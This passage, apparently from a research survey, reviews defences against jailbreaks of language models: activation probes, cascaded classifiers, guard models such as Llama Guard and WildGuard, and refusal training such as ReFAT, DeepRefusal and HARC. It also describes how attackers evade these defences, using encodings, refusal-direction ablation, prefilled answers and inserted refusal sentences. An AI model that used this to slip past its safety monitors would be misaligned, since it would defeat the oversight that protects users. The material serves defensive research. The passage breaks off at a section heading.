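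Escalation sends the request to a second detector before anything happens to the answer. The second detector can be a person or a separate language model that reads the text itself. Neither is limited to what the first model's activations represent. The second detector can also dismiss a false alarm, whereas steering affects a harmless answer as soon as its condition is met.

Let m₁ be the probe's miss rate and f₁ its false-alarm rate, and let m₂ and f₂ be the second detector's rates on the requests that reach it. If the system stops only what both detectors flag, then:

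missed harmful requests = m₁ + (1 − m₁)·m₂

stopped harmless requests = f₁·f₂

Suppose the probe misses 2% of harmful requests and flags 5% of harmless ones, while the second detector misses 10% and flags 1%. The system then misses 11.8% of harmful requests and stops 0.05% of harmless ones. Escalation cuts false alarms sharply, but no later stage can catch a harmful request that the probe passed, so the probe's threshold needs to be low.

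### Probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. This work led to the use of probes in Gemini's public products. The probes read activations from one middle layer while Gemini 2.5 Flash processes the prompt. They worked well on short prompts, but simple designs failed on long ones, which can reach a million tokens.

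Averaging a probe's scores over a long prompt can hide a short harmful passage. If 50 harmful tokens score 8 each in a prompt of 100,000 tokens and the rest score −1, the average is about −0.996, compared with −1 if the harmful passage weren't there. Taking the highest score instead keeps the 8, but every extra token adds another chance of a false alarm. One probe that relied on the highest scores flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

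The researchers chose a compromise design that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens, using weights the probe learns, and then uses the highest of these averages. The table compares it with simpler probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to act as a classifier. The "security questions" are harmless requests that resemble attacks, and the "rewritten attacks" are attacks that another model disguised.

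| Detector | Ordinary requests flagged | Security questions flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 1.1% | 11.4% | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Probe with learned weights over the whole prompt | 0.3% | 10.1% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Selected probe, highest window | 0.7% | 6.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
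| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.3% | 14.1% | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The new design nearly solved the problem of long prompts without training on them. Training an older design on long prompts gave similar results but cost 22 times as much. Conversations that turn harmful over several messages remained hard, as they were for Bullwinkel and colleagues' probe on the circuit-breaker model.

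The miss rates are high partly because the researchers set thresholds by counting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. They chose this weighting because real attacks are rare. A developer who only wanted to escalate flagged traffic could choose a lower threshold and miss fewer attacks.

A cascade can combine a probe with a language model by using two thresholds. It passes requests that the probe scores below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to the language model. In tests, a cascade that sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. The cascade could beat Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The probe by itself cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models.

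### A probe that only escalates

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade at Anthropic that screens for dangerous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The probe reads activations from every layer as the model writes, so it has to classify text before the answer is complete.

This makes training awkward, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two answers may begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one of them become harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the scores z over 16 tokens at a time and weight the training error at each position t:

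weight at t = exp(z_t) / sum of exp(z) over all positions

If three positions score −2, 0 and 3, their weights are about 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.7%. In a harmful exchange, training therefore concentrates on the part that already looks harmful, and the opening can keep a low score. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalizes any confident false alarm. Both the averaging and the weighting reduced successful attacks, and combining them worked best.

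On about 7,000 recorded attempts to get around safeguards, this probe missed about 1.4%. It performed nearly as well as a separate classifier built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, while adding almost no computation. By one of the paper's estimates, a probe on all layers of a large model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate model with 4 billion parameters. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests, which would matter if flagged requests were refused.

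In the final system, a high probe score sends the exchange to the Haiku classifier, and a weighted sum of the two scores (55% probe, 45% classifier) determines whether the system refuses. This combination did better than two separate classifiers, apparently because a probe and a classifier make less similar mistakes than two classifiers do.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month, without letting it affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic for a second check, and the system would have refused 0.05%. If the system had refused everything the probe flagged, it would have refused more than a hundred times as many requests.

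The table compares it with Anthropic's earlier designs. Red-teamers, people paid to look for weaknesses, tried to get answers to eight dangerous questions. An attack counts as a serious weakness if it got answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Red-teaming queries | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
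| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses less than one-fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier. It isn't clearly more robust, since the difference between one weakness and two could easily be chance. The systems also protected different models, and the reward scheme changed during testing. Still, red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding an attack that worked on all eight questions, which is good evidence that the large reduction in compute didn't make the safeguard easy to break.

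### Attackers who optimise against the probe

In *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses*, Bailey, Serrano and colleagues (2024) found that probes which catch ordinary jailbreaks can fail when attackers optimise against them.

The Anthropic results are the strongest sign of progress since then, but the attackers could only write prompts and see the output. They didn't know the probe's score, so they had little to guide their search. Even so, experts working outside the paid programme found attacks that worked on all eight questions against the earlier cascade of two classifiers, though this took considerable effort and automated tools. The Gemini researchers say their methods don't much reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

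Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, tried to build a detector that is harder to evade. They copied activations from harmful requests into similar harmless ones and checked where this caused a refusal. The effect was strongest in the middle layers just after the harmful word, and weaker at the end of the prompt, where many detectors are applied. The earlier signal can't be affected by later text, so it may survive an attack that suppresses the signal at the end of the prompt.

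Their detector, SALO, scans a block of layers and tokens for short patterns and keeps the strongest match. They trained it on about 5,500 prompts, after removing known jailbreaks, and set its threshold so that it flagged 10% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. The table gives the share of attacked requests that SALO and a linear probe each caught.

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B, linear probe | SALO | Mistral-7B, linear probe | SALO | Llama-3.1-8B, linear probe | SALO |
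|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised text after the request | 82.9% | 88.3% | 71.0% | 96.5% | 64.2% | 85.4% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 96.5% | 99.4% | 68.1% | 99.4% | 87.3% | 98.8% |
| Automatically written jailbreak prompts | 99.2% | 98.8% | 32.0% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 100.0% |

SALO's largest gains were on Mistral. On plain XSTest prompts, it was no better overall than the linear probe (AUCs of 0.93 to 0.95 for SALO and 0.93 to 0.97 for the probe), so its advantage is specific to attacks.

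Keeping the strongest match seems to matter more than finding patterns across tokens. A version that averaged over the prompt caught none of the automatically written jailbreaks on Llama, while one that processed each position separately and kept the maximum caught 98% of them and 80% of the attacks with optimised text. Averaging caused the same weakness with Gemini's long prompts.

Hu and colleagues also ran an adaptive test on Qwen2.5-7B with 70 harmful prompts. The attacker had white-box access to the model and to SALO, and knew the threshold. SALO's detection rate fell from 98.6% to 84.3%. The share of prompts that drew harmful answers also fell, from 25.7% to 7.0%, because the changes that evaded detection often made the request unintelligible to the model. Only one prompt both escaped detection and got a harmful answer, a request for a review of a product the writer had never used.

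Hu and colleagues' test is too small to support their conclusion that an attacker can't suppress the signal without destroying the harmful meaning. It used a short search that strongly favoured evading SALO over getting a harmful answer, and the attack had worked on only about a quarter of the prompts even when it didn't have to evade SALO. A more capable attacker might find wording that evades SALO and still gets a harmful answer. SALO also depends on the model recognising the harm, so it may miss encoded requests that the model can't interpret.

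## Guard models that read harmful content and still pass it

A guard model such as Llama Guard 3 reads a user's prompt, another model's answer, or both, and writes a short verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe". It serves as the detector in a larger safeguard, so every attack it lets through counts as a miss. Because the text passes through dozens of layers before the guard gives its verdict, the guard may never have represented the harmful content, or it may have represented it and still returned "safe".

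Guard models' verdicts may not use all the information in their activations. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier on the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B, the general model that Meta fine-tuned to make Llama Guard 3 8B. The classifier averaged an F1 score of 86.3 on seven benchmarks, compared with 77.0 for the guard. The comparison favors the classifier because it was trained on data from those same benchmarks. The classifier also uses the general model's activations, so its score can't show what the guard itself represents.

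### Four outcomes and two repairs

*Unread or Unenforced?* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies the activations of two guards, Llama Guard 3 8B and WildGuard 7B, as they process harmful requests hidden by encodings. Testers usually report only a block rate, the share of such requests that a guard marks unsafe. The paper also estimates whether the guard's activations carry the harmful content. Combined with the guard's verdict, this gives four possible outcomes.

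| | Guard blocks | Guard passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content found in activations | Blocked on content | Read but not blocked |
| Harmful content not found | Blocked without reading | Never read |

Zhang and colleagues recommend more or better safety training for a guard that has read the content but not blocked it, because the information needed for the verdict is already there. They argue that training the verdict can't help a guard that has never read the content. That guard would need something else, such as a separate step that decodes the prompt first. A guard that often blocks without reading is probably reacting to how encoded text looks, and would block harmless encoded text too.

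### Reading the activations and the verdict in one pass

The requests come from JailbreakBench, which pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics, so a probe can't succeed by recognising the topic. Zhang and colleagues ran all 200 in plain text and under 19 encodings. They trained a linear probe on the plain-text activations to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to the activations on encoded text. A probe retrained on encoded text could have learned any difference between the two sets, even if the guard had decoded nothing.

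The verdict comes from the same pass through the guard, which blocks a request if "unsafe" scores higher than "safe" at the token where the verdict appears. No text has to be generated or judged, but the scores must be read at the right token. Zhang and colleagues first read one guard's verdict at the wrong token and got a block rate of zero for a guard that blocks almost everything.

### How a probe that reads length can seem to read harm

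The harmful requests average 86.0 characters and the harmless ones 73.8. A rule that calls longer requests harmful has an AUC of 0.654. The encodings preserve the difference in length, so the rule works equally well on a cipher that the guard can't read. If the probe has learned length, or something correlated with it, from the plain text, that will carry over to the cipher and look like recognition of harm.

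The usual significance test doesn't catch this. It shuffles the labels many times and counts how often the shuffled AUC reaches the probe's. With 100 requests in each class, shuffled AUCs vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.04, so 0.654 is nearly four standard deviations above chance. Zhang and colleagues had picked the probe's best result from 64 combinations of layer and token, so they made the test stricter by also taking the best of 64 in each of 200 shuffles. Even then, 17 of the 19 encodings passed for Llama Guard and 12 for WildGuard.

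They then shuffled labels only among requests of similar length. If 13 requests in a group of 20 long ones are labeled harmful, 13 still are after every shuffle. A probe that relies on length therefore scores about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, and no longer stands out. After this control, six encodings remained for Llama Guard and seven for WildGuard.

Phrasing is another such cue. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found that probes for harmful requests were more than 98% accurate on data like their training data, but a classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well. They then made the requests harmless while keeping the phrasing, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The accuracy of a probe on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 99.5% to 20.6% because it still classified most of the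 requests as harmful. Matching requests by topic, as Zhang and colleagues did, removes some of these cues but not necessarily differences in phrasing.

### Encodings that the models can't decode

Guards can only return verdicts, so Zhang and colleagues asked the general model behind each guard to write out the decoded text. Llama-3.1-8B, the model behind Llama Guard, never decoded 12 of the 19 encodings, and the Mistral model behind WildGuard never decoded 14. If the guards inherit this inability, Llama Guard could read at most seven encodings and WildGuard at most five, so at least ten of Llama Guard's 17 admitted encodings and at least seven of WildGuard's 12 were false positives. One undecodable encoding for Llama Guard and three for WildGuard passed even the length control.

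The undecodable encodings show how well the probe can score when there is nothing to read. Zhang and colleagues used them to set a floor:

floor = mean AUC on undecodable encodings + 2 standard deviations

If the mean were 0.60 and the standard deviation 0.04, an encoding would need an AUC above 0.68 to exceed the floor. Four encodings exceeded the floor for each guard. None of them was undecodable, but this is weak evidence that the floor works, because it was calculated from the undecodable encodings.

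The floor removed what had been the study's most striking result. On one cipher, Llama Guard had seemed to read 77 of 100 harmful requests and block none. Its base model can't decode that cipher at all. Three similar results for WildGuard, at 66 to 76 per 100, fell for the same reason. A faulty probe does the most damage where a guard blocks least, as an approximate formula shows:

read but not blocked ≈ share read × (1 − share blocked)

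If the probe wrongly counts 77% of requests as read, a guard that blocks nothing will appear to read and pass 77 of every 100 requests, but one that blocks 90% will appear to read and pass only about 8.

### Requests that the probe has already seen

The encoded requests are the same 200 requests the probe was trained on. Activations have thousands of coordinates, so a probe trained on 200 examples can memorise which requests are harmful and then classify them correctly in encoded form. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the probe on half the requests in plain text and tested it on encoded versions of the other half, averaging over 200 random splits. The highest AUC fell from 0.985 to 0.845.

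The smaller training set might have caused the drop, so they also scored each probe on encoded versions of the requests it had trained on. With encodings that change only the surface of the text, the AUC was 0.15 to 0.24 higher on these requests than on unseen ones, compared with a gap of at most 0.05 for undecodable encodings. A probe can recognise a memorised request only if the guard represents its encoded and plain versions similarly, so the floor, which came from undecodable encodings, could not have revealed the memorisation. The memorisation also suggests that the guards recovered some of the text's content, though not necessarily its harmfulness.

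Testing on unseen requests removed one of Llama Guard's encodings. For the zero-width encoding, it lowered the measured rate of requests read but not blocked from 17 to 8 per 100 for Llama Guard and from 23 to 7 per 100 for WildGuard. Zhang and colleagues regard the new rates as lower bounds and note that their ranges across the splits, 2 to 16 and 2 to 14 per 100, exclude zero.

But these rates should be compared with 25% rather than zero. A request counts as read if it scores above 75% of the harmless requests in the same encoding, so a quarter of all requests would count as read even if the probe had no information. Llama Guard passed 17 of the 100 harmful zero-width requests and WildGuard passed 29, so about 4 and 7 of these would count as read by chance. Llama Guard's rate is twice the chance level, though its range includes the chance level, and WildGuard's rate is no higher than chance.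 Across all zero-width requests, the probe separates harmful from harmless with an AUC of about 0.77 in both guards. This is fair evidence that the guards represent much of the harmful content, but weak evidence that they represented it in the requests they passed.

### A control for the verdict, and what is left

Each encoded request came with a short sentence naming the encoding, which might make a guard more likely to block the request. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found that probes meant to show whether a model recognises a test largely track the format of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues adapted that design and put plain text after the sentence naming the encoding. For one encoding, WildGuard blocked 44 of 100 harmless plain requests that followed this sentence, but only 25 of 100 harmful encoded ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore discarded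 an apparent rate of 56 per 100 requests read but not blocked.

| Control added | Encodings left, Llama Guard 3 | Encodings left, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shuffle | 17 | 12 |
| Shuffle among similar lengths | 6 | 7 |
| Floor from undecodable encodings | 4 | 4 |
| Test on unseen requests | 3 | 4 |
| Plain text after the same sentence | 3 | 3 |

One of the last three leaves every word readable, so it serves only as a comparison. The other two, zero-width and one more, are surface encodings. For each, the range of read-but-not-blocked rates includes zero in both guards.

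The ciphers all remain unmeasured. Neither guard blocks more than 2 in 100 harmful requests under any of them, but the guards may still be able to read ciphers, because a linear probe at one layer and token may miss content that a guard stores in another form. On another unmeasured encoding, Llama Guard blocks 85 of 100 harmful requests and WildGuard blocks none, and the study can't explain the difference.

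The guards rarely blocked a request without reading it, at most 1 in 100 on the remaining encodings. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the guards don't simply react to the look of encoded text. However, they used a lenient threshold for counting a request as read, and a probe trained on the same requests. With the usual threshold and requests the probe wasn't trained on, the rate was 7 to 26 per 100, so it is still unclear whether the guards simply react to the look of the text.

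### Changing the guard's activations

Zhang and colleagues never alter the activations, so they can't show that the information the probe found was available to the guard when it produced its verdict. Two other studies intervene on guards using ordinary text.

In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) added a refusal sentence to otherwise unchanged harmful answers. At least one of three such sentences changed WildGuard's verdict from harmful to harmless on 37.7% of the answers, while unrelated sentences did so on 0.7%. WildGuard's training data may explain this, since all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests in it are labelled "unharmful". Feng and colleagues then switched off a small set of attention heads and MLP neurons in each of seven guards, including WildGuard and Llama Guard 3. The average share of verdicts that refusal sentences changed from harmful to harmless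 fell from 16.4% to 3.4%.

The guards must therefore still have been computing something about the harmful content when the added sentence changed the verdict. This comes closer to showing causally that a guard can read content without acting on it, although Feng and colleagues didn't measure the content's representation directly. Part of the gain may also come from a lower threshold for calling an answer harmful, because the guards caught more harmful answers in general after the change while their average F1 score stayed about the same.

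Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found a failure that is harder to place among the four outcomes. Karne rewrote 647 harmful requests in indirect, direct and blunt wording without changing their aim. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones. In another guard, Qwen3Guard, the score along a harm direction also fell as the wording softened, so that guard was partly failing to read the harm.

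For the indirect requests that the model Gemma-4-31B had answered, Karne then shifted Qwen3Guard's activations by the average difference between indirect and blunt wording. The share flagged rose from 26% to 100%, with the text unchanged. A random shift of the same size had no effect. With the harm direction removed, the shift still raised the share to 85%, and a shift computed from harmless requests raised it to 96%. The guard's verdict evidently depends on how blunt a request seems, as well as on the harm the guard represents.

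Retraining reduced the problem. After Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings, it caught 89% of the unseen harmful indirect requests that Gemma had answered, up from 24%. This version flagged only 1.1% of harmless indirect requests, but it flagged 9% of harmless requests that contain alarming words, up from 0.4%. A version trained with only the harmful requests in all three wordings caught 98% of the harmful indirect requests but also flagged 16% of the harmless ones.

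Training also changed the guard's internal reading, although the labels covered only the verdict. The share of answered requests that scored above the threshold along the harm direction rose from 13% in the original guard to 95% after training. Zhang and colleagues may therefore separate the two repairs too sharply, at least for indirect wording. Learning to decode a cipher could be much harder.

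### A limit on fast filters

Some prompts may evade any small guard, however well its developers train it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) proved in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is a language model and a source of adversarial prompts that draw harmful answers from it, such that no filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish the adversarial prompts from the harmless ones.

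The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which are problems that can be created quickly but take a set amount of time to solve, even with many processors. It also assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The filter has to let nearly all harmless prompts through, and it can't see the model's weights while it is running. "Much faster" usually means that when the model can take t steps, the filter is limited to t^ε steps, for some ε between 0 and 1. If ε were 1/2 and the model could take a trillion steps, the proof would apply to filters limited to a million.

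Real guards are not usually that much faster than the models they protect. Ball and colleagues note that the largest Llama Guard has about 12 billion parameters and that leading models are much bigger. But even a guard a hundredth of the model's size does roughly a hundredth of the work per token, while the filter in the example does a millionth. The theorem also proves only that such a model exists, and an earlier version, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025), acknowledges that the model in the proof may behave in a contrived way. The result means that, without access to a model's internals, nobody can build a single fast filter guaranteed to protect every model. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates this by suggesting that the result holds for any system that relies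 on filters.

The idea has nevertheless worked in practice. Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues used it in an attack that needs only text access. According to Zhang and colleagues, the attack defeated four commercial systems and fourteen open guards. Fairoze told Quanta Magazine that it used no cryptography. In Ball and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 2 let through 34% of a set of known jailbreak prompts in plain text and 66% to 88% of them when they were encoded.

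These attacks aim for prompts that the guard never reads. Training the verdict further wouldn't help against the prompts in the theorem, and Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering needs computation comparable to the model's own and access to its internals. A probe on the protected model's activations has that access, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. The probe can read the content once the model has decoded it but, like SALO, depends on the model recognising the harm. In Karne's tests, two probes on Gemma's activations and a version of Latent Guard caught only 21% to 24% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Gemma's own harm reading was much lower on those requests than on the ones it refused.

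## Training that strengthens refusal or ties it to recognition

Probes and guard models add a detector to the model they protect. A developer who can retrain the model may prefer to improve the model's own refusals. The developer can train it to refuse even when its refusal direction is suppressed, which should lower r, the failure rate of the response. The developer can also train it to refuse whenever it recognises harm, which should strengthen the link between recognition and refusal.

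### Training without the refusal direction

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) compared the activations of harmful requests before and after four kinds of jailbreak. In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, successful attacks shifted the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When the researchers reset the component along that direction to its average for harmful requests without a jailbreak, the same attacks mostly stopped working.

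Adversarial training normally runs attacks during training so that the model can learn from them, which is slow. ReFAT, the method Yu and colleagues propose, removes the refusal direction instead and treats this as a stand-in for any attack. Averaged over the training examples, its loss is:

loss = −p · log P(refusal | harmful request, direction removed) − (1 − p) · log P(refusal | harmful request) − log P(helpful answer | harmless request)

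Here p is the probability of removing the direction. Suppose p is 0.5, and the model gives the right refusal a probability of 0.9 normally and 0.1 without the direction. The first two terms are then 1.15 and 0.05, so nearly all the training pressure is toward refusing without the direction. The direction changes as the weights change, so ReFAT recomputes it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. This takes about 1.5 forward passes per training step, compared with 2,566 for a method that searches for attack prompts. The finished model runs with nothing removed.

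| Attack success | Llama-3-8B | Refusal training | ReFAT | Mistral-7B | Refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 10.4% | 4.9% | 7.6% | 41.1% | 13.5% | 5.8% |
| Optimised text after the request | 27.1% | 28.3% | 13.3% | 63.5% | 57.5% | 16.6% |
| Requests rewritten by another model | 29.9% | 29.1% | 11.5% | 69.7% | 43.4% | 21.8% |
| Refusal direction ablated | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |

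Ordinary refusal training on the same data hardly helped Llama-3 against these attacks, so the gain came from the ablation and not from training on more refusals. MMLU accuracy fell by at most 0.7 points.

It's less clear that ReFAT strengthens only the response. The direction it removes mixes harmfulness with the decision to refuse, so a model trained without that direction may learn another way to refuse or another way to recognise harm. Asking the trained model whether a request is harmful while ablating the direction, as Zhao and colleagues might have done, would help distinguish these two possibilities.

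Either way, ReFAT can't do much about a request that the model represents as harmless, since the last term of the loss trains the model to answer such requests. Yu and colleagues illustrate the remaining failures with attacks that made Llama-3 answer in Italian or slang, and they suggest computing the direction from more varied instructions. Recognition may have been weak in these cases, or refusal may not have carried over to another language. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found the second problem in a multilingual model. The model's harmfulness directions for English and several Indian languages had cosines of about 0.9 or higher, yet it refused unevenly across languages because it produced refusals in later layers along different directions.

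### Random ablation and redundant refusals

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced DeepRefusal in *Beyond Surface Alignment*. During training, it randomly selects layers, then tokens within those layers, and removes the refusal direction there. Layers and tokens are each selected with probability 0.5, so the direction is removed from any given token at any given layer a quarter of the time. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, so that the model learns to refuse even after starting to give one.

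On Llama-3-8B, this cut the success rate of refusal ablation from 92.5% to 0.2%, and that of an attack that writes the start of the answer from 86.8% to 0.4%. Without the harmful openings, the second attack still succeeded 83.7% of the time. But refusals of harmless requests rose from 20.0% with no ablation in training to 28.5% with the probabilities at 0.5, and to 49.5% when the method removed the direction everywhere.

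Xie and colleagues computed the refusal direction once, before training. When they recomputed it during training, as ReFAT does, ablation still bypassed the model's refusal 75.8% of the time, and they found the recomputed directions unstable. This is hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' results, and I know of no independent result that settles the disagreement.

 

For Llama-2, attacks using the original model's refusal direction no longer worked at all on the trained model, but attacks using a direction recomputed from the trained model succeeded 36.9% of the time. Training had evidently moved part of the refusal to a new direction, so testing only the old direction would miss the remaining vulnerability.

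Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, address this by repeating the procedure ten times. Each round finds a direction whose removal stops refusals, removes it together with all the earlier ones, and trains the model to refuse again. If the first two directions are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), removing them turns an activation of (3, 4, 5) into (0, 0, 5), and the model has to learn to refuse using only the third component.

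On Llama-3-8B, ablating all ten directions at once raised attack success from 0% to only 1%. In a version where each round removed only the newest direction, ablating all ten raised attack success to 97%. That model also had several directions that could cause a refusal, but they didn't work as backups for each other.

Across five models and six attacks, attack success averaged 1.6% with Coalson and Hong's method, compared with 3.3% for DeepRefusal and 2.1% for latent adversarial training, which trains a model against optimised disturbances to its activations. The difference from latent adversarial training could be due to chance, but Coalson and Hong's models also answered more harmless prompts (88.5% compared with 77.6%). Three of the attacks were tuned to each defended model, which makes the result stronger. Coalson and Hong left ReFAT out of the comparison because they couldn't reliably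 reproduce its results.

### Harmfulness and refusal during the answer

Backups for refusal are no use when nothing sets them off. *HARC*, by Chua and colleagues, therefore starts from the link. It measures the harmfulness and refusal directions at the end of the prompt, as Zhao and colleagues did, and adds two more from the first 32 tokens of the answer:

answer harmfulness = mean of h on harmful answers − mean of h on ordinary answers

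answer refusal = mean of h on refusals − mean of h on harmful answers

The model normally refuses harmful requests, so Chua and colleagues obtained the harmful answers by ablating the prompt's refusal direction. They then compared three jailbreaks that need only text access. The table describes successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B at layer 27.

| Attack | Harmfulness at the prompt | Refusal at the prompt | Both directions during the answer |
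|---|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | Active | Suppressed | Strongly active |
| Request rewritten by another model | Suppressed | Active | Strongly active |
| Request disguised as a coding task | Suppressed | Suppressed | Weakly active |

The first attack seems to disrupt the response or its link to recognition, while the other two seem to disrupt recognition itself. The pattern is less clear in Qwen2.5-7B, where both directions stay at moderate to high levels at the prompt under the first two attacks.

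Chua and colleagues conclude from the last column that the model recognises harmful content while writing it, even if it missed the harm in the request. That is plausible, and circuit breakers also caught some disguised attacks only after the model had begun to answer. But the harmfulness direction for answers comes from comparing harmful text with ordinary text, so it may partly reflect subject matter. Chua and colleagues also plotted each attack at the token where its signal peaked, which makes the signal look stronger than it is across the whole answer.

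Recognition during the answer also has to come early. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, tested a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against an attack that writes the first words of the model's answer. Adding the harmfulness direction over the first half of a short answer raised the refusal rate to 42%, about the same as adding it throughout. Adding it over the second half at double strength gave a refusal rate of 6%.

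### The coupling loss

HARC trains a small set of added weights with a hinge loss, which stops pushing once a value passes a set margin. For a harmful prompt:

loss = max(0, 0.5 − cos(h₁, harmfulness)) + max(0, 0.5 − cos(h₂, refusal))

Here h₁ is the activation at the last token of the instruction and h₂ is the activation at the template token that follows. For a harmless prompt, the loss is the sum of the two cosines, with negative values counted as zero.

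In a two-dimensional example, the harmfulness direction is (1, 0) and the refusal direction is (0, 1). A persona prompt with a harmful request produces h₁ = (4, 3) and h₂ = (4, −3). The cosine of h₁ with the harmfulness direction is 0.8, which exceeds the margin, so the first term is zero. The cosine of h₂ with the refusal direction is −0.6, so the second term is 1.1. Training can bring the loss to zero by moving h₂ to (4, 3), which raises that cosine to 0.6. If a harmless prompt produced the original activations, the loss would be 0.8, and training would reduce the harmfulness signal instead.

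HARC also applies the same hinge loss to the average activation over the start of the answer. It uses the loss at up to four layers, chosen because harmfulness and refusal are well separated there, and updates the directions every 200 steps. Two further terms train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and to keep its original output probabilities on harmless ones.

The coupling loss trains the harmfulness and refusal signals to appear on the same prompts but, despite its name, doesn't require one to cause the other. Each term depends on only one direction, so in the example the refusal term would be 1.1 whether or not the model had recognised the harm. After training, the two directions were more similar at the chosen layers, and persona prompts and rewritten requests moved towards ordinary harmful ones. One could test the link by suppressing the harmfulness direction and checking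 whether this reduces refusals more than it did before training.

The ablations show that the hinge terms still matter. On Llama, training on refusals while preserving harmless output gave an average score of 0.233 across three attacks. Adding the prompt loss lowered it to 0.120, adding the answer loss instead lowered it to 0.113, and adding both lowered it to 0.120. The answer loss therefore added no robustness on top of the prompt loss, although the full method refused the fewest harmless XSTest requests.

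### HARC compared with other defences

Each attack score in the table is an average over four attacks. A language model graded each answer from 1 to 5, and Chua and colleagues rescaled the average grade to run from 0 to 1, so a score of 0.430 means an average grade of 2.72, not a 43% success rate. CoCoNot, like XSTest, measures refusals of harmless requests, and the capability score is an average over five tests.

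| Model and method | Attack score | Coding attack only | XSTest refusals | CoCoNot refusals | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 0.430 | 0.350 | 10.9% | 7.4% | 0.668 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.120 | 0.277 | 11.3% | 5.4% | 0.666 |
| RepBend | 0.078 | 0.295 | 87.8% | 80.5% | 0.551 |
| CAST | 0.355 | 0.343 | 28.3% | 26.2% | 0.559 |
| HARC | 0.092 | 0.290 | 3.5% | 8.1% | 0.670 |
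| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 0.632 | 0.417 | 9.1% | 9.4% | 0.714 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.509 | 0.392 | 5.7% | 8.1% | 0.701 |
| RepBend | 0.019 | 0.025 | 100% | 100% | 0.462 |
| CAST | 0.589 | 0.402 | 12.6% | 13.4% | 0.698 |
| HARC | 0.133 | 0.340 | 2.6% | 4.2% | 0.717 |

HARC offers the best balance here, but some of the other methods may not have been tested fairly. RepBend, which pushes activations on unsafe text far from their original values, refused every harmless request on Qwen. Chua and colleagues had to reimplement it from the published description, so their version may be at fault. For CAST, they describe a refusal vector but no condition vector. If they steered every request, they tested CAST without its detector, which would explain why it refused so many harmless requests.

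Circuit breakers are the most informative comparison. On Llama they did almost as well as HARC, and slightly better against the coding attack. On Qwen they did far worse, even after Chua and colleagues trained them longer and tried other layers. This fits Yunis and colleagues' experience that circuit breakers are hard to tune.

HARC also lowered the attack score on larger models, from 0.618 to 0.064 on Llama-3.1-70B and from 0.523 to 0.148 on Qwen2.5-72B. However, Qwen2.5-72B's refusal rate on CoCoNot rose from 2.7% to 14.8%.

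### Coding attacks, retraining and adaptive attacks

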